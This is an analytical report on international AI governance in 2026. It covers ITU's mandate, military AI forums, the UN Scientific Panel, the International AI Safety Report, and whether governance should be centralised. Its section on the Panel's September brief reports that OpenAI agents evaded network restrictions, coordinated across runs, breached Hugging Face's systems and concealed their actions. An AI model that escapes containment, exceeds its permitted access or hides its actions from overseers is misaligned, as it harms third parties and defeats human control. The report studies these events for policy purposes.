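The prohibition would have mattered more than the name. Nobody has agreed on what AI governance covers, so, read literally, the ban could have stopped ITU's courses for officials and forced it to leave the secretariat of the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue. It might also have covered technical standards, because governments use them to regulate. On a narrower reading, ITU could have kept its standards and courses and avoided only advice on what laws to pass. The ITU Council, whose 48 member states control the budget and oversee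 how staff carry out policy, would probably have chosen between these readings.

The proposal was consistent with the administration's general position. In New Delhi in February, White House adviser Michael Kratsios had said "we totally reject global governance of AI", Common Dreams reported. The proposal also fits a much older dispute over the Internet. Russia and China have wanted governments to have more control through ITU, while the United States and its allies have defended a system in which companies, engineers and civil society also take part. In *ITU Shatters Glass Ceiling*, Alexander (2026) argues that the American side has largely won and that open conflict over the Internet is fading. Alexander used to handle these questions for the US government and is hardly neutral, but an American win would help explain why Washington wants to prevent a similar dispute over AI.

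### Arguments for a narrow and a broad mandate

Like the United States, the EU wanted ITU to respect its limits. The positions it approved in June, set out in the Council of the EU's *ITU's plenipotentiærkonference 2026 (den 9.-27. november 2026 i Doha)* (2026), supported an ITU that focuses on its mandate and avoids overlap with other organisations. The EU also opposed any nominal increase in the unit used to set members' contributions. But it praised AI for Good and wanted ITU to keep working with other UN agencies on trustworthy AI. It hoped the results of that work would fit with laws such as its own AI Act, so it could hardly have accepted a ban on work that supports regulation.

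김 (2026) makes the most detailed case for restraint in the commentary *전쟁과 AI 시대의 국제전기통신연합*. 김, a Korean professor who held senior posts at ITU until 2025, argues that if ITU moves into general AI policy, it will duplicate other bodies' work and spread its money and responsibility too thinly. ITU's draft budget for 2028–2031 is 646.4 million Swiss francs, or about 160 million a year, which must cover everything from satellite orbits to rural Internet access.

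Kim also doubts that ITU manages its existing work well enough. By January 2026, it had carried out only 40.3% of the recommendations it had accepted from the UN's inspectors between 2017 and 2024. The average was 81.2%, and ITU came last among 28 organisations. Kim wants ITU to show the Council how high-profile projects such as AI for Good relate to its core work, what they cost and what they achieve. Before Doha, Australia similarly asked for more transparency, sound finances and stronger supervision by the Council.

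Supporters of a broader role point to the needs of countries that have little AI of their own. Egypt's resolution in Baku reflected these needs, as did a proposal from Saudi Arabia and Nigeria for cooperation on shared infrastructure. Even 김 warns against neglecting the AI divide. A small country may have one ministry for both telecommunications and AI, and its officials already know ITU. For them, a course on AI governance is a natural addition to one on network policy.

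Bilel Jamoussi, deputy director of ITU's standardisation bureau, regards international standards as the most practical starting point for cooperation on AI governance, because governments have found it so hard to agree on anything else. Tomas Lamanauskas, ITU's deputy secretary-general, considers binding global frameworks essentially unachievable at present. If they are right, strictly separating standards from governance would remove one of the few remaining ways to cooperate. However, both men work for ITU, which would gain from a wider role.

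The case for a narrow mandate is strongest on general AI standards, because SC 42 already writes them and a second set costs everyone more. It is much weaker on training, because few other organisations reach as many telecommunications ministries as ITU, and a course in one country doesn't harm similar courses elsewhere. The American proposal would have set the wrong limit, since it could have ended the training while a Chinese-led benchmark for foundation models continued as a purely technical standard. A better rule would require ITU to check with SC 42 before starting any AI standard that isn't mainly about telecommunications.

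### What the Doha conference agreed

The conference settled on priorities by consensus, according to Gibson. On AI, members want ITU to promote secure and interoperable use, support international standards and best practices that make communication technologies more efficient and resilient, and help developing countries build skills. *ITU expands global digital agenda from AI to lunar communications* (Arete News, 2026) describes this as an agreement to expand ITU's AI work.

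Neither account mentions Resolution 214. ITU posted the provisional Final Acts, the conference's official decisions, on 27 November, but CircleID reported the next day that only authorised users could open them. The resolution's final wording is therefore not publicly available. The conference may have accepted the American changes, rejected them, agreed on a compromise or left the text unchanged. The closing announcement uses the term "AI", but a press release isn't a legal text, so it doesn't show how the resolution is worded. Of the 179 states that took part, 158 signed the Final Acts, but the signatures don't show which states supported which position on AI.

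Bogdan-Martin, an American, won a second term as Secretary-General without an opponent, and Seizo Onoe of Japan remains in charge of standardisation. At the same conference, the United States tried to restrict ITU's work on AI and secured another term for the person who had expanded it. These two actions may be consistent. Whatever the resolution now requires, the Secretary-General and the Council will decide what it means in practice, and the United States also has a seat on the Council.

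### Subjects outside the civilian mandates

Some tasks fall outside any international body's powers. In 2026, OpenAI notified UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, of activity that had targeted its system more than 16,000 times. UNCTAD then called for mandatory reporting of such incidents, according to Arete News. But UNCTAD, like the OECD and SC 42, can't require a company to report anything.

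Military AI is the largest subject that governments have deliberately left out of these bodies' mandates. In resolution 79/325, the General Assembly limited the UN Panel and the Global Dialogue to non-military AI. This probably made it easier to create them without a vote, because states with large armed forces would have examined any text on weapons much more closely. The Council of Europe's Statute and its AI convention both exclude national defence. The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

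The limit is clearly worded but hard to apply to general-purpose models. The Panel can report how well a model finds software flaws, which an army could exploit as easily as a criminal, but it can't assess what happens when an army uses the same model to help choose targets. Governments discuss that use elsewhere.

| Forum | Subject | How it decides |
|---|---|---|
| Expert group under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in Geneva | Lethal autonomous weapons | Consensus |
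| First Committee of the UN General Assembly, in New York | Autonomous weapons and military AI more widely | Majority vote |
| UN Security Council | Threats to international peace, including those from AI | Nine of 15 votes, with no veto |
| Summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, which the Netherlands and South Korea started in 2023 | Military uses of AI in general | Each state chooses whether to endorse a text |

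Autonomous weapons select and attack targets without further action by a person. In 2019, the Geneva group agreed on 11 guiding principles for these weapons, including that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them. In 2023, governments asked the group to draft elements of a possible agreement before the convention's 2026 review conference. The group decides by consensus, so any party to the convention can hold up its work.

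Supporters of a treaty have therefore also gone to the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. In December 2024, the Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks in New York, with Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. This is a much clearer case of forum shopping than anything at ITU, because the subject and most participants stayed the same and mainly the voting rule changed.

The UN and the Red Cross have since renewed their appeal for binding prohibitions, and Arete News reported that governments were close to deciding whether to start negotiations. A majority could negotiate without the leading military powers. States did this with the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed country has joined it.

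## Whether the forums produce a shared understanding of AI

Governments left civilian AI within these bodies' mandates, and the United Nations presented the Panel's preliminary report as an effort to "build a shared understanding of AI". Governments can share an understanding at four levels, and have got much further at some than others. They share a fair amount of vocabulary but few measurements. Scientists from many countries agree on a body of evidence, which governments rarely dispute but have never had to accept. There is little agreement on how serious the risks are or what should come first.

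| Level | What would count as success | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | Officials in different countries apply the same term to the same system or event | Good for "AI system", partial for "incident", poor for "loss of control" |
| Measurements | Two governments test the same model and get results close enough to support the same decision | Ten institutes can do this on simple tests; most governments can't test advanced models at all |
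| Evidence | Governments that disagree about policy start from the same findings | Broad agreement among experts, no formal acceptance by governments |
| Seriousness and priorities | Governments rank the risks in a similar order and act on the ranking | Little agreement |

### Vocabulary

The OECD's definition of an AI system, which EU law largely copies, is the clearest success at this level. The OECD's definition of an AI incident has had less influence. More than two years after the OECD published it, Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council that the world still needed a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Tanner and colleagues report that California and New York have been coordinating their own definition.

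The OECD definition works in practice. When AI agents from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the OECD's monitor classed the event as an incident because it had already caused disruption and harm to property. The entry, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026), is dated 25 July, nine days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Software writes these entries, and the OECD doesn't treat them as its official view, but a person applying the definition would probably have reached the same result.

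The UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report define "loss of control" differently. The Panel defines it as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The Report uses the term for a worse situation, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. The Hugging Face break-in could count under the Panel's definition, because for a few days nobody reliably constrained the agents, but it doesn't count under the Report's, because people stopped them. Two ministers could therefore agree on the facts but disagree about whether a loss of control has already happened, each correctly applying a different definition.

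Some vocabulary for AI risk has spread further than diplomacy would suggest, so China and Western governments can at least sort risks in the same way. Participants in a policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise noted that Chinese AI law contains the international safety reports' three categories of risk: misuse, malfunction and systemic risk.

At the Global Dialogue in Geneva, Costa Rica proposed a "minimum viable interoperability" by 2027, covering shared terminology, comparable risk classifications, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports and tests in several languages. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) describes these measures as technical and not overtly political, so countries can adopt them even when relations are tense. That seems right for documentation and multilingual tests, but it is too optimistic about terminology, since the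 United States tried to rename AI in an ITU resolution three months later.

### Measurements

In the AI safety institutes' joint tests, different testers got nearly the same score on a simple maths test, but not on a reading test for which each team wrote its own instructions. Agreement on tests of dangerous capabilities would be much more valuable, but it is further away. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Security Council for common standards to measure the capabilities of frontier AI and assess its risks, which suggests he did not think adequate ones existed.

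Governments could also end up with two sets of measurements. In July, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tests and resources for evaluating foundation models. China is not in the network of institutes, and the United States is unlikely to rely on tests that a Chinese state academy coordinates. Some participants in the July discussion expected the two countries to split over standards for AI agents.

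Most countries have no measurements of their own to compare. The United Nations report says that even many advanced economies lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models. The American government is in a much better position because its testing institute, CAISI, has agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government access to some models up to 30 days before release. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order doesn't mention testing and leaves CAISI's parent agency in a consultative role, so officials may not measure much in those 30 days. Other governments will learn any results only if the American government or the company shares them.

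### Two reports on three risks

The best test of agreement on the evidence is whether the UN Panel and the International AI Safety Report reached the same conclusions. The 2026 edition of the safety report came out in February, five months before the Panel's report. The table compares the two reports on three very different risks.

| Risk | International AI Safety Report, February 2026 | UN Panel, July 2026 |
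|---|---|---|
| Loss of jobs | No effect on total employment so far, but some signs of weaker demand for people starting out in exposed occupations | Employment of young Americans in exposed jobs has fallen; Danish data show almost no effect |
| Biological weapons | Several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices | Novices may be able to misuse advanced models; scientists poorly understand how far AI raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic |
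| Loss of control | Current systems lack the necessary capabilities, but are improving in relevant areas and more often recognise tests | No reliable way exists to keep control of highly autonomous systems, and evidence is growing that agents violate instructions |

The reports agree closely enough on jobs that a labour ministry could use either one. Both find a possible effect on young workers and no clear effect on other workers, and both leave the long-term outcome open.

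The safety report and the Panel also make compatible points about biological weapons. The safety report emphasizes what developers did when they were unsure, while the Panel emphasizes what scientists don't know. Neither gives governments a figure for how much more likely an attack has become.

The difference is largest for loss of control. In February, the safety report stated that current systems can't yet cause it. The Panel emphasised missing safeguards and did not offer the same reassurance. The two statements are compatible, because a system can be too weak to escape control permanently even if nobody has a reliable way to control a stronger one. But an official who read only the Panel's report would be more worried than one who read only the safety report.

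Participants in the July discussion saw the two reports as a main reason different forums were converging on AI risks. They noted that both cover labour disruption, biosecurity, individual autonomy, deepfake harassment and cyberattacks, and that both find gaps in how developers measure and reduce risks before release.

### How independent the agreement is

Bengio chairs one report and co-chairs the other, and the Panel cites the safety report for several of its findings. Agreement between the two is strong evidence only if they could have disagreed. Suppose an official thinks a finding has a 50% chance of being true and that each report would judge it correctly 80% of the time. One report supporting the finding raises the probability to 80%. A second raises it to 94% if it is fully independent, but leaves it at 80% if it only repeats the first.

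The truth is somewhere in between and depends on the risk. The findings on jobs come from American and Danish employment data that anyone can check, so it hardly matters who chaired the reviews. The overlap matters most for loss of control, because the research is young, much of it comes from a small group of laboratories and evaluators, and Bengio has campaigned on the subject for years. A government that distrusts his judgment gains little from a second review that also relies on it.

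However, Bengio could not write the Panel's report alone. The text needed broad consensus, so members from Russia, China and the United States, or the specialists in law, education and children's rights, could have blocked the passages on control. The praise from Fudan University is some evidence that people in Shanghai also found the report credible.

The Panel could make its agreement with the safety report more informative with little extra work. Members who had no part in the safety report could draft the pages on loss of control for the 2027 edition, and the Panel could mark which conclusions it reached from the original studies and which it took from the safety report.

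### What governments put first

In the UN's consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, ahead of safety. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also scored highly.

The ranking is better evidence of different needs than of governments disbelieving the scientists. For example, a ministry in a small country and a safety charity in London could agree completely about the facts, and both put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%, but still have different priorities. The ministry can't influence what a laboratory in California does, but it can train 500 civil servants, so it would rank capacity-building first. The charity can lobby the laboratory and its government, so it would rank safety first.

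Safety and capacity also overlap as priorities. If most countries can't assess a frontier model, then funding evaluators and computing power in those countries improves safety as well as capacity. A government that asks for training may want its officials to check suppliers' claims or only to use chatbots, and the ranking doesn't distinguish between the two.

Still, the ranking can't rule out a disagreement about facts. The consultation pooled responses from rich and poor governments, and organisations chose whether to write in, which probably favoured those already worried about safety. To separate beliefs from needs, the UN could ask each participant before the next session how likely and severe it thinks each risk is, and what it would fund first with a fixed budget. If governments gave much lower probabilities than scientists, more evidence might change their minds, but if the probabilities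 were similar, another scientific report would do little to change the ranking.

At the General Assembly in September 2026, speakers raised AI in 128 of 194 statements, compared with five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The increase shows that governments are paying attention to AI, but it doesn't show that they understand it in the same way, since a speech about AI's promise for farmers counts the same as one about runaway agents.

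### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The UN Panel's first thematic brief, of 21 September 2026, is the best case for testing whether the forums produce a shared understanding of AI, because it presented governments with findings about a real event while they were meeting. Between May and July, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and evaluations got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems, all without a person directing the individual steps.

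The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded that three conditions for loss of control had come together outside a laboratory: a misaligned goal (one that conflicted with what people intended), the capability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Panel's press release, calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the "immediate lesson". The Panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they did. It also thought that safety may be becoming a matter of collective security, because a failure in one company can spread across borders and no single country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern.

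In *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The Panel also did not know whether today's safeguards would work against agents that understand them and plan around them. It reviewed how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity manage their risks, but made no recommendations.

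Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, so the brief took 67 days, less than the 12-week ballot on whether to start an ISO standard. The Panel had planned briefs on the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance instruments, but took up the incident first. Working this quickly meant less checking. The Panel released the text as an "advance unedited version", and Oweke notes that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports in any case.

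Two days later, the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and Bengio spoke at it. France had called the meeting as the Council's president for that month, and the Panel had timed the brief for the same week, so the short gap between them doesn't show rapid uptake. The brief served more as a fresh example for the meeting than as its cause. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics, which supported the Panel's point about borders. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported the findings the day they came out in *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026), though reporting a finding about two American companies doesn't commit the Chinese government to anything.

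Standards bodies work on a longer timescale. If a national body had proposed a new ISO or IEC project on the day of the brief, the ballot would normally stay open until 14 December. ITU can move faster, and its group on verifying agents' identities started in July, before the brief. It will take at least another year to see whether the Panel's account changes what a standard requires.

### A dispute about what the incident was

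Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) make the sharpest objections to the brief in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, because the company gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and enforced its rules weakly. In their view, the Panel presented a failure of oversight as a technical mystery about the model and moved blame away from the company. They also object to language such as saying that agents "willingly" made a sacrifice, arguing that a model's written reasoning only reflects which words are plausible given its training and the input.

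They are right that the language overstates what anyone can show about a model's motives. But the central finding doesn't depend on that language. Investigators can use system records to establish which systems the agents entered, whatever the agents wrote about it. The claim that OpenAI's own choices produced the behaviour is also compatible with misalignment. OpenAI didn't want its agents to break into another company, but its training and test produced agents that did. The Panel had also named poor cybersecurity as the first lesson, so it hadn't ignored the company's failures.

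The critics also say that liability for corporate misbehaviour is already reason enough to act, without settling the contested argument about catastrophe. A government that thinks the extinction scenario is fantasy and one that thinks it is likely could both make OpenAI pay for the damage. So governments can sometimes agree on a measure without agreeing on how serious the risk is. The Panel would reply that liability has limits, because courts may struggle to establish causes and reasonable care, and because some losses would be too large for any company to cover, such as those from the failure of a country's power grid, even if a company can compensate Hugging Face.

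### Whether experts change what governments want

The political scientist Peter Haas made the classic argument that experts can create a shared understanding among governments, in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992). When a problem is complex and new, governments often don't know what policy would serve their interests, so they turn to specialists who share a policy aim, standards of evidence and beliefs about causes. The specialists explain the problem's causes and effects, and some take jobs in ministries. Governments then see their interests differently, and if the same community advises several of them, their policies become more alike. Haas's best-known case was pollution in the Mediterranean, where countries that distrusted each other accepted common controls. The controls were strongest where marine scientists had gained influence at home.

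David Cash and colleagues, in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), asked why some assessments have this effect and others don't. They found that three qualities matter:

- Credibility: the evidence and arguments are scientifically sound.
- Salience: the assessment deals with what decision-makers need to know, when they need it.
- Legitimacy: the process was fair and respected different interests and values.

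Improving one quality can damage another. Releasing the September brief quickly made it highly salient, because leaders were in New York that week, but it also reduced the brief's credibility somewhat, because nobody had finished editing the text. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, then called at the Security Council for the licensing of frontier AI. The Panel had recommended nothing, but a government that opposes licensing could reasonably wonder whether he had the policy in mind all along.

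Sceptics think that governments mostly pick the science that suits them. Daniel Sarewitz argued in *How Science Makes Environmental Controversies Worse* (2004) that research on a complex problem produces enough different findings for each side to support the position it already held. Governments could use the evidence on jobs this way. Without misrepresenting the Panel, a government that wants to tax automation could cite the findings on young Americans, and one that doesn't could cite the findings on Denmark.

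If Haas is right, governments should change their positions after new evidence, most of all when they are uncertain, whereas the sceptics would expect governments to keep their positions and cite new findings to support them. At the launch of the Panel's report in July, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said "We can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). He was assuming that knowledge would lead to action, and the conduct of the two leading AI powers is a hard test of that assumption.

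### The United States and China in 2026

The American position on international governance barely moved. In June, a week before the Panel reported, a senior State Department official said governments should approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" and not primarily through restriction (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In September, President Trump called AI oversight a "globalist scheme" (Roytburg, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, 2026) and wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is". Gold's *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (2026) contrasted his position even with that of the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping.

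All five permanent members spoke on the same subject at the Security Council meeting on 23 September, which allows a closer comparison. The table draws on the Center on International Cooperation, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026), and Xinhua's account of China's speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026).

| Government | On the risk | On who should act |
|---|---|---|
| France | AI's capabilities must not outpace people's ability to understand and control it | States should write common rules within the UN |
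| United Kingdom | AI brings its full benefits only with regulation in place | Governments must ensure safety and make companies transparent |
| China | Regulation and emergency response must keep improving | The UN should be the main channel |
| Russia | Human control over AI comes first | Each state should decide on controls for itself |
| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to pause | Dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" |

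The speakers disagreed more about authority over AI than about its dangers. Four of the five accepted some need for control or regulation. Even the American speaker, who opposed a pause and global governance, did not argue that frontier AI is harmless.

American conduct at home supports this reading. The same administration asked for early access to frontier models and delayed the release of one, Anthropic's Fable 5, which it would have had little reason to do if it saw no serious risk. The evidence does seem to have affected American policy, but as a matter of national security, and there is no sign it came from the UN. Washington has its own evaluators and direct access to the companies. Haas's theory may therefore describe what happens inside the American government better than what happens between governments.

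China's conduct also fits the sceptics' view, though it looks more cooperative. Its ambassador told the Council that countries should align their technical standards and avoid exclusive "small circles", an obvious criticism of American alliances. He also promoted the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework. China has a veto in the Security Council and many allies in the General Assembly, so it would lose less influence under a UN framework than under almost any alternative.

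The appearance of the safety reports' categories in Chinese law is better evidence of learning, because a country doesn't need to write them into its laws to look cooperative abroad. Tanner and colleagues report that participants disagreed about how far this learning goes. Some thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only once they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence, while others thought recent American models had already begun to change policymakers' minds.

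Both governments also agreed in September to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. Each wanted to hear about the other's accidents, even though they had reached no common view on catastrophe. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested a similar approach to the Council, starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The evidence from 2026 suggests that shared science helps most where governments already have a common interest and mainly need to know what to watch for.

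### What the companies haven't published

Any shared understanding depends on evidence that companies control. The Panel's brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, which also needed access. Some of the behaviour in OpenAI's systems dated from May, but governments and the public did not learn about the break-in until July, when Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed it. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's own network, the Panel might not have known there was an incident to write about.

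The problem is likely to grow. According to the United Nations report, leading developers have begun to restrict models that exceed their own risk thresholds. This is probably good for safety, but it means that outsiders can't test the models that worry developers most. A government in direct contact with the company may know a lot about these models, while the other 190 or so have to wait for what the company chooses to publish. Two governments can then reach opposite views of a risk even if both reason well from the evidence they have.

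Companies shouldn't publish everything about an incident, because details of a new way to break into computer systems would help attackers. Participants in the July discussion suggested that companies share some information with the public and the rest only with institutions and evaluators. After a break-in, the public report could include the date, the type of system, the harm and how people stopped it, while evaluators received the full records. Altman, a leading developer, and Bengio, a leading critic of developers, both asked the Security Council for better incident reporting. OpenAI could start filing reports in the OECD's common format before governments agree on how dangerous AI is.

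## Whether one central body would do better than many

No international body can make an AI company hand over its evidence, or make a standards committee respond to a scientific panel. Some people therefore want a single organisation with authority over AI, usually modelled on the agencies for nuclear energy or civil aviation. Others think several bodies can adapt faster, and that a powerful central one would be hard to create and easily blocked.

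### What earlier treaties suggest

In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) examine this question using the history of trade, climate and other agreements. They treat centralisation as a matter of degree. Trade is highly centralised because most of it comes under the WTO, while no single body oversees the hundreds of environmental treaties.

A central body's main advantage is power, which can extend beyond its own field. For example, negotiators of environmental treaties have avoided trade measures for fear of breaking WTO rules. Without a central body, treaties can work against each other for years. The Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, encouraged manufacturers to switch to hydrofluorocarbons. These are potent greenhouse gases, and governments took almost three decades to correct the mistake.

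Nobody has created a central body for AI, so this advantage is untested there. The WTO, the most powerful institution in the comparison, has also become a weaker example. Its appeals body, a central part of the institution, stopped hearing cases two months before the paper came out because one member, the United States, had blocked the appointment of new judges.

The efficiency argument has held up better. Cihon and colleagues expected separate forums to duplicate work and to shut out countries and charities that can't afford to attend them all. In the second week of July 2026, the UN Global Dialogue, ITU's AI for Good summit and a UN forum on digital development overlapped in Geneva. China's World AI Conference followed a week later in Shanghai, and then a series of Asia-Pacific meetings on AI, according to a list by Tanner and colleagues. A ministry with two AI specialists could not have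 followed all these meetings. UN Secretary-General António Guterres later said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). This can hardly be literally true, because UNESCO's members had already adopted a text on AI ethics, but many of these countries had clearly played little part in the work elsewhere.

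On the other side, central institutions take a long time to set up. In 1947, 19 countries needed eight months to agree to cut tariffs by 26%. In the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties needed 91 months to agree to a 38% cut. Cihon and colleagues expected AI to be especially difficult because a few countries have far more at stake than the rest, and companies know more than governments. They were right about binding agreements, since the Council of Europe's AI treaty is still not in force. But the UN created its Panel and Dialogue, neither of which is binding, within a year of promising them.

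A central body can also be brittle. Lobbyists have only one target, and a failure affects every subject the body deals with, whereas separate bodies would all have to fail at once to do the same damage. For example, the United States proposed banning ITU from work that supports AI governance. If ITU had been the world's only AI body, the ban could have ended international work on the subject. Because there are others, such as the OECD and the Council of Europe, the work could have carried on. Having many bodies protects less well against lobbying than against a veto, though, because large companies can afford to send people to every forum.

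Cihon and colleagues also argue that an agreement can rarely have both strict rules and wide membership. In 2015, negotiators kept the legal obligations in the Paris climate agreement light so that the American president could join without Senate approval, but the United States later left. AI texts have mostly followed the same pattern.

The effects of forum shopping have been mixed, as the paper predicted. Canada and France proposed an international panel on AI in 2018. The United States vetoed it in the G7, and its sponsors took the idea to the OECD, where it became the Global Partnership on AI. The UN created a scientific panel in 2025. If there had been only one forum, the American veto might have ended the proposal in 2019. Even with several forums, governments waited seven years for the panel.

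Separate bodies sometimes organise themselves. The WTO grew out of an earlier trade agreement and many regional and sectoral ones over several decades. To find out whether this is happening in AI, Cihon and colleagues suggested monitoring whether the bodies contradict each other, try to complement each other, and fill gaps without being told to. By December 2026, contradictions were few and mostly about definitions, and the standards bodies had set up liaisons and a joint database. The bodies have done worst at filling gaps.

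### Eight tasks and who does them

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight tasks that governments might need to carry out internationally. The group included researchers from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, as well as Yoshua Bengio, who now co-chairs the UN Panel. They divided the tasks among four possible institutions, which could be new or grow out of existing ones:

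- A Commission on Frontier AI would give governments a common scientific account of AI's opportunities and risks, as the climate panel does for its subject.
- An Advanced AI Governance Organization would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance.
- A Frontier AI Collaborative, run jointly by governments and companies, would give poorer countries access to advanced systems, much as the alliance Gavi does with vaccines.
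- An AI Safety Project would give leading researchers computing power and access to models, on the pattern of CERN, the European physics laboratory.

The table compares their account of 2023 with the position now.

| Task | International work in 2023 | Position in December 2026 | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build consensus on opportunities and risks | OECD, Global Partnership on AI, G7, ITU | UN Panel; International AI Safety Report | Yes |
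| Set safety norms and standards | ISO and IEC | SC 42, ITU and the network of AI safety institutes; no agreed limits on dangerous capabilities | Partly |
| Help countries apply standards | Very little | Training from ITU, UNESCO and others, much of it on general AI policy | Partly |
| Conduct or support safety research | Early proposals | Joint tests by ten institutes; no shared laboratory | Partly |
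| Give countries access to advanced AI | None listed | Training and small projects; proposals for a fund and shared computing power | Partly |
| Monitor compliance | Very little | Voluntary company reports to the OECD; no international inspections | No |
| Control inputs such as chips | Export controls by a few countries | National decisions | No |
| Develop frontier AI jointly | Early proposals | No joint project | No |

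The UN Panel resembles the proposed commission, and it has faced both difficulties that Ho and colleagues foresaw. Its subject became politicised, as the American vote against its members showed, and there was too little research on the most serious risks.

Ho and colleagues also asked which tasks would reduce geopolitical risks, such as the pressure on a government to regulate lightly so that its companies keep up with a rival's. They judged that only monitoring compliance and controlling inputs clearly would, and no international body does either. Both would require governments to accept inspection or give up some control over their own industry. The existing bodies are unlikely to take on either task on their own, because most depend on voluntary cooperation.

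The lack of a joint project to build frontier AI matters less. Such a project would be very expensive and could add another competitor to the race its supporters worry about. A joint safety laboratory looks more useful, and the ten institutes could start one with their existing staff. They would still need companies to give them access to models, and Ho and colleagues warn that such a laboratory could draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

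### Guterres's call from Bridgetown

On 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes and elsewhere took part, according to Xinhua's *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* (2026). In his speech, Guterres asked states to "develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight, according to The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). Speaking to journalists the same day, he asked states to "begin discussions" on one, a much weaker request that they could meet with a single meeting.

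According to allAfrica, he wanted countries to agree on safeguards and standards, test AI in similar ways, and set minimum transparency rules. Independent evaluators would examine and oversee the most advanced models. Countries that couldn't apply the framework alone would get help.

Most of this would extend existing work. Independent oversight would be new, because no international body now has the right to examine a company's model. But Guterres doesn't seem to want one organisation to do everything. He said in Bridgetown that no single model for handling AI risks suits every country. The next day, he told the Security Council that governments should use the Panel and the Dialogue to build cooperation, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026).

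The timing is difficult. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and when he spoke, governments had not yet chosen his successor. His deadline of November 2027 comes only six months after the Dialogue's next session, where governments first have to look for common understandings. The larger obstacle is that the United States, which has most of the world's leading AI developers, rejects global governance of AI.

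The summit's call to action dealt mostly with a different need, AI capacity in developing countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that it urged governments, companies and foundations to invest more in that capacity. Participants also proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI models, so that each country could use a basic amount of computing power. Guterres has separately proposed a global fund for capacity-building. The framework might end up containing little beyond money and chips, because governments could agree on those much sooner than on oversight.

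There were some signs of firmer commitments. President Emmanuel Macron of France told the summit by video that 18 heads of state and government had signed the Paris Call. Nine governments had backed it two weeks earlier. He also argued that companies should have to accept its principles to sell in a country's market.

### Coordination without a new authority

A more modest idea is for the UN to coordinate the bodies that already exist. In the July policy discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise, one participant compared this role to conducting an orchestra. The comparison somewhat overstates the UN's authority, because ISO, the OECD and the G7 have not agreed to follow its lead as musicians follow a conductor's. Other participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much unless the United States and China first cooperated on something specific, such as how to respond to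 incidents involving models with public weights.

Chatham House describes a more developed version from the Geneva meeting, called the "Dialogue of Dialogues". It would link existing initiatives and let small coalitions go ahead without waiting for the rest. Some countries might pool computing power, while others might work with companies on common standards for watermarks or deepfake detection. If several countries accepted the same evaluation methods, a developer in a poor country could test a product once and use the results in all of them.

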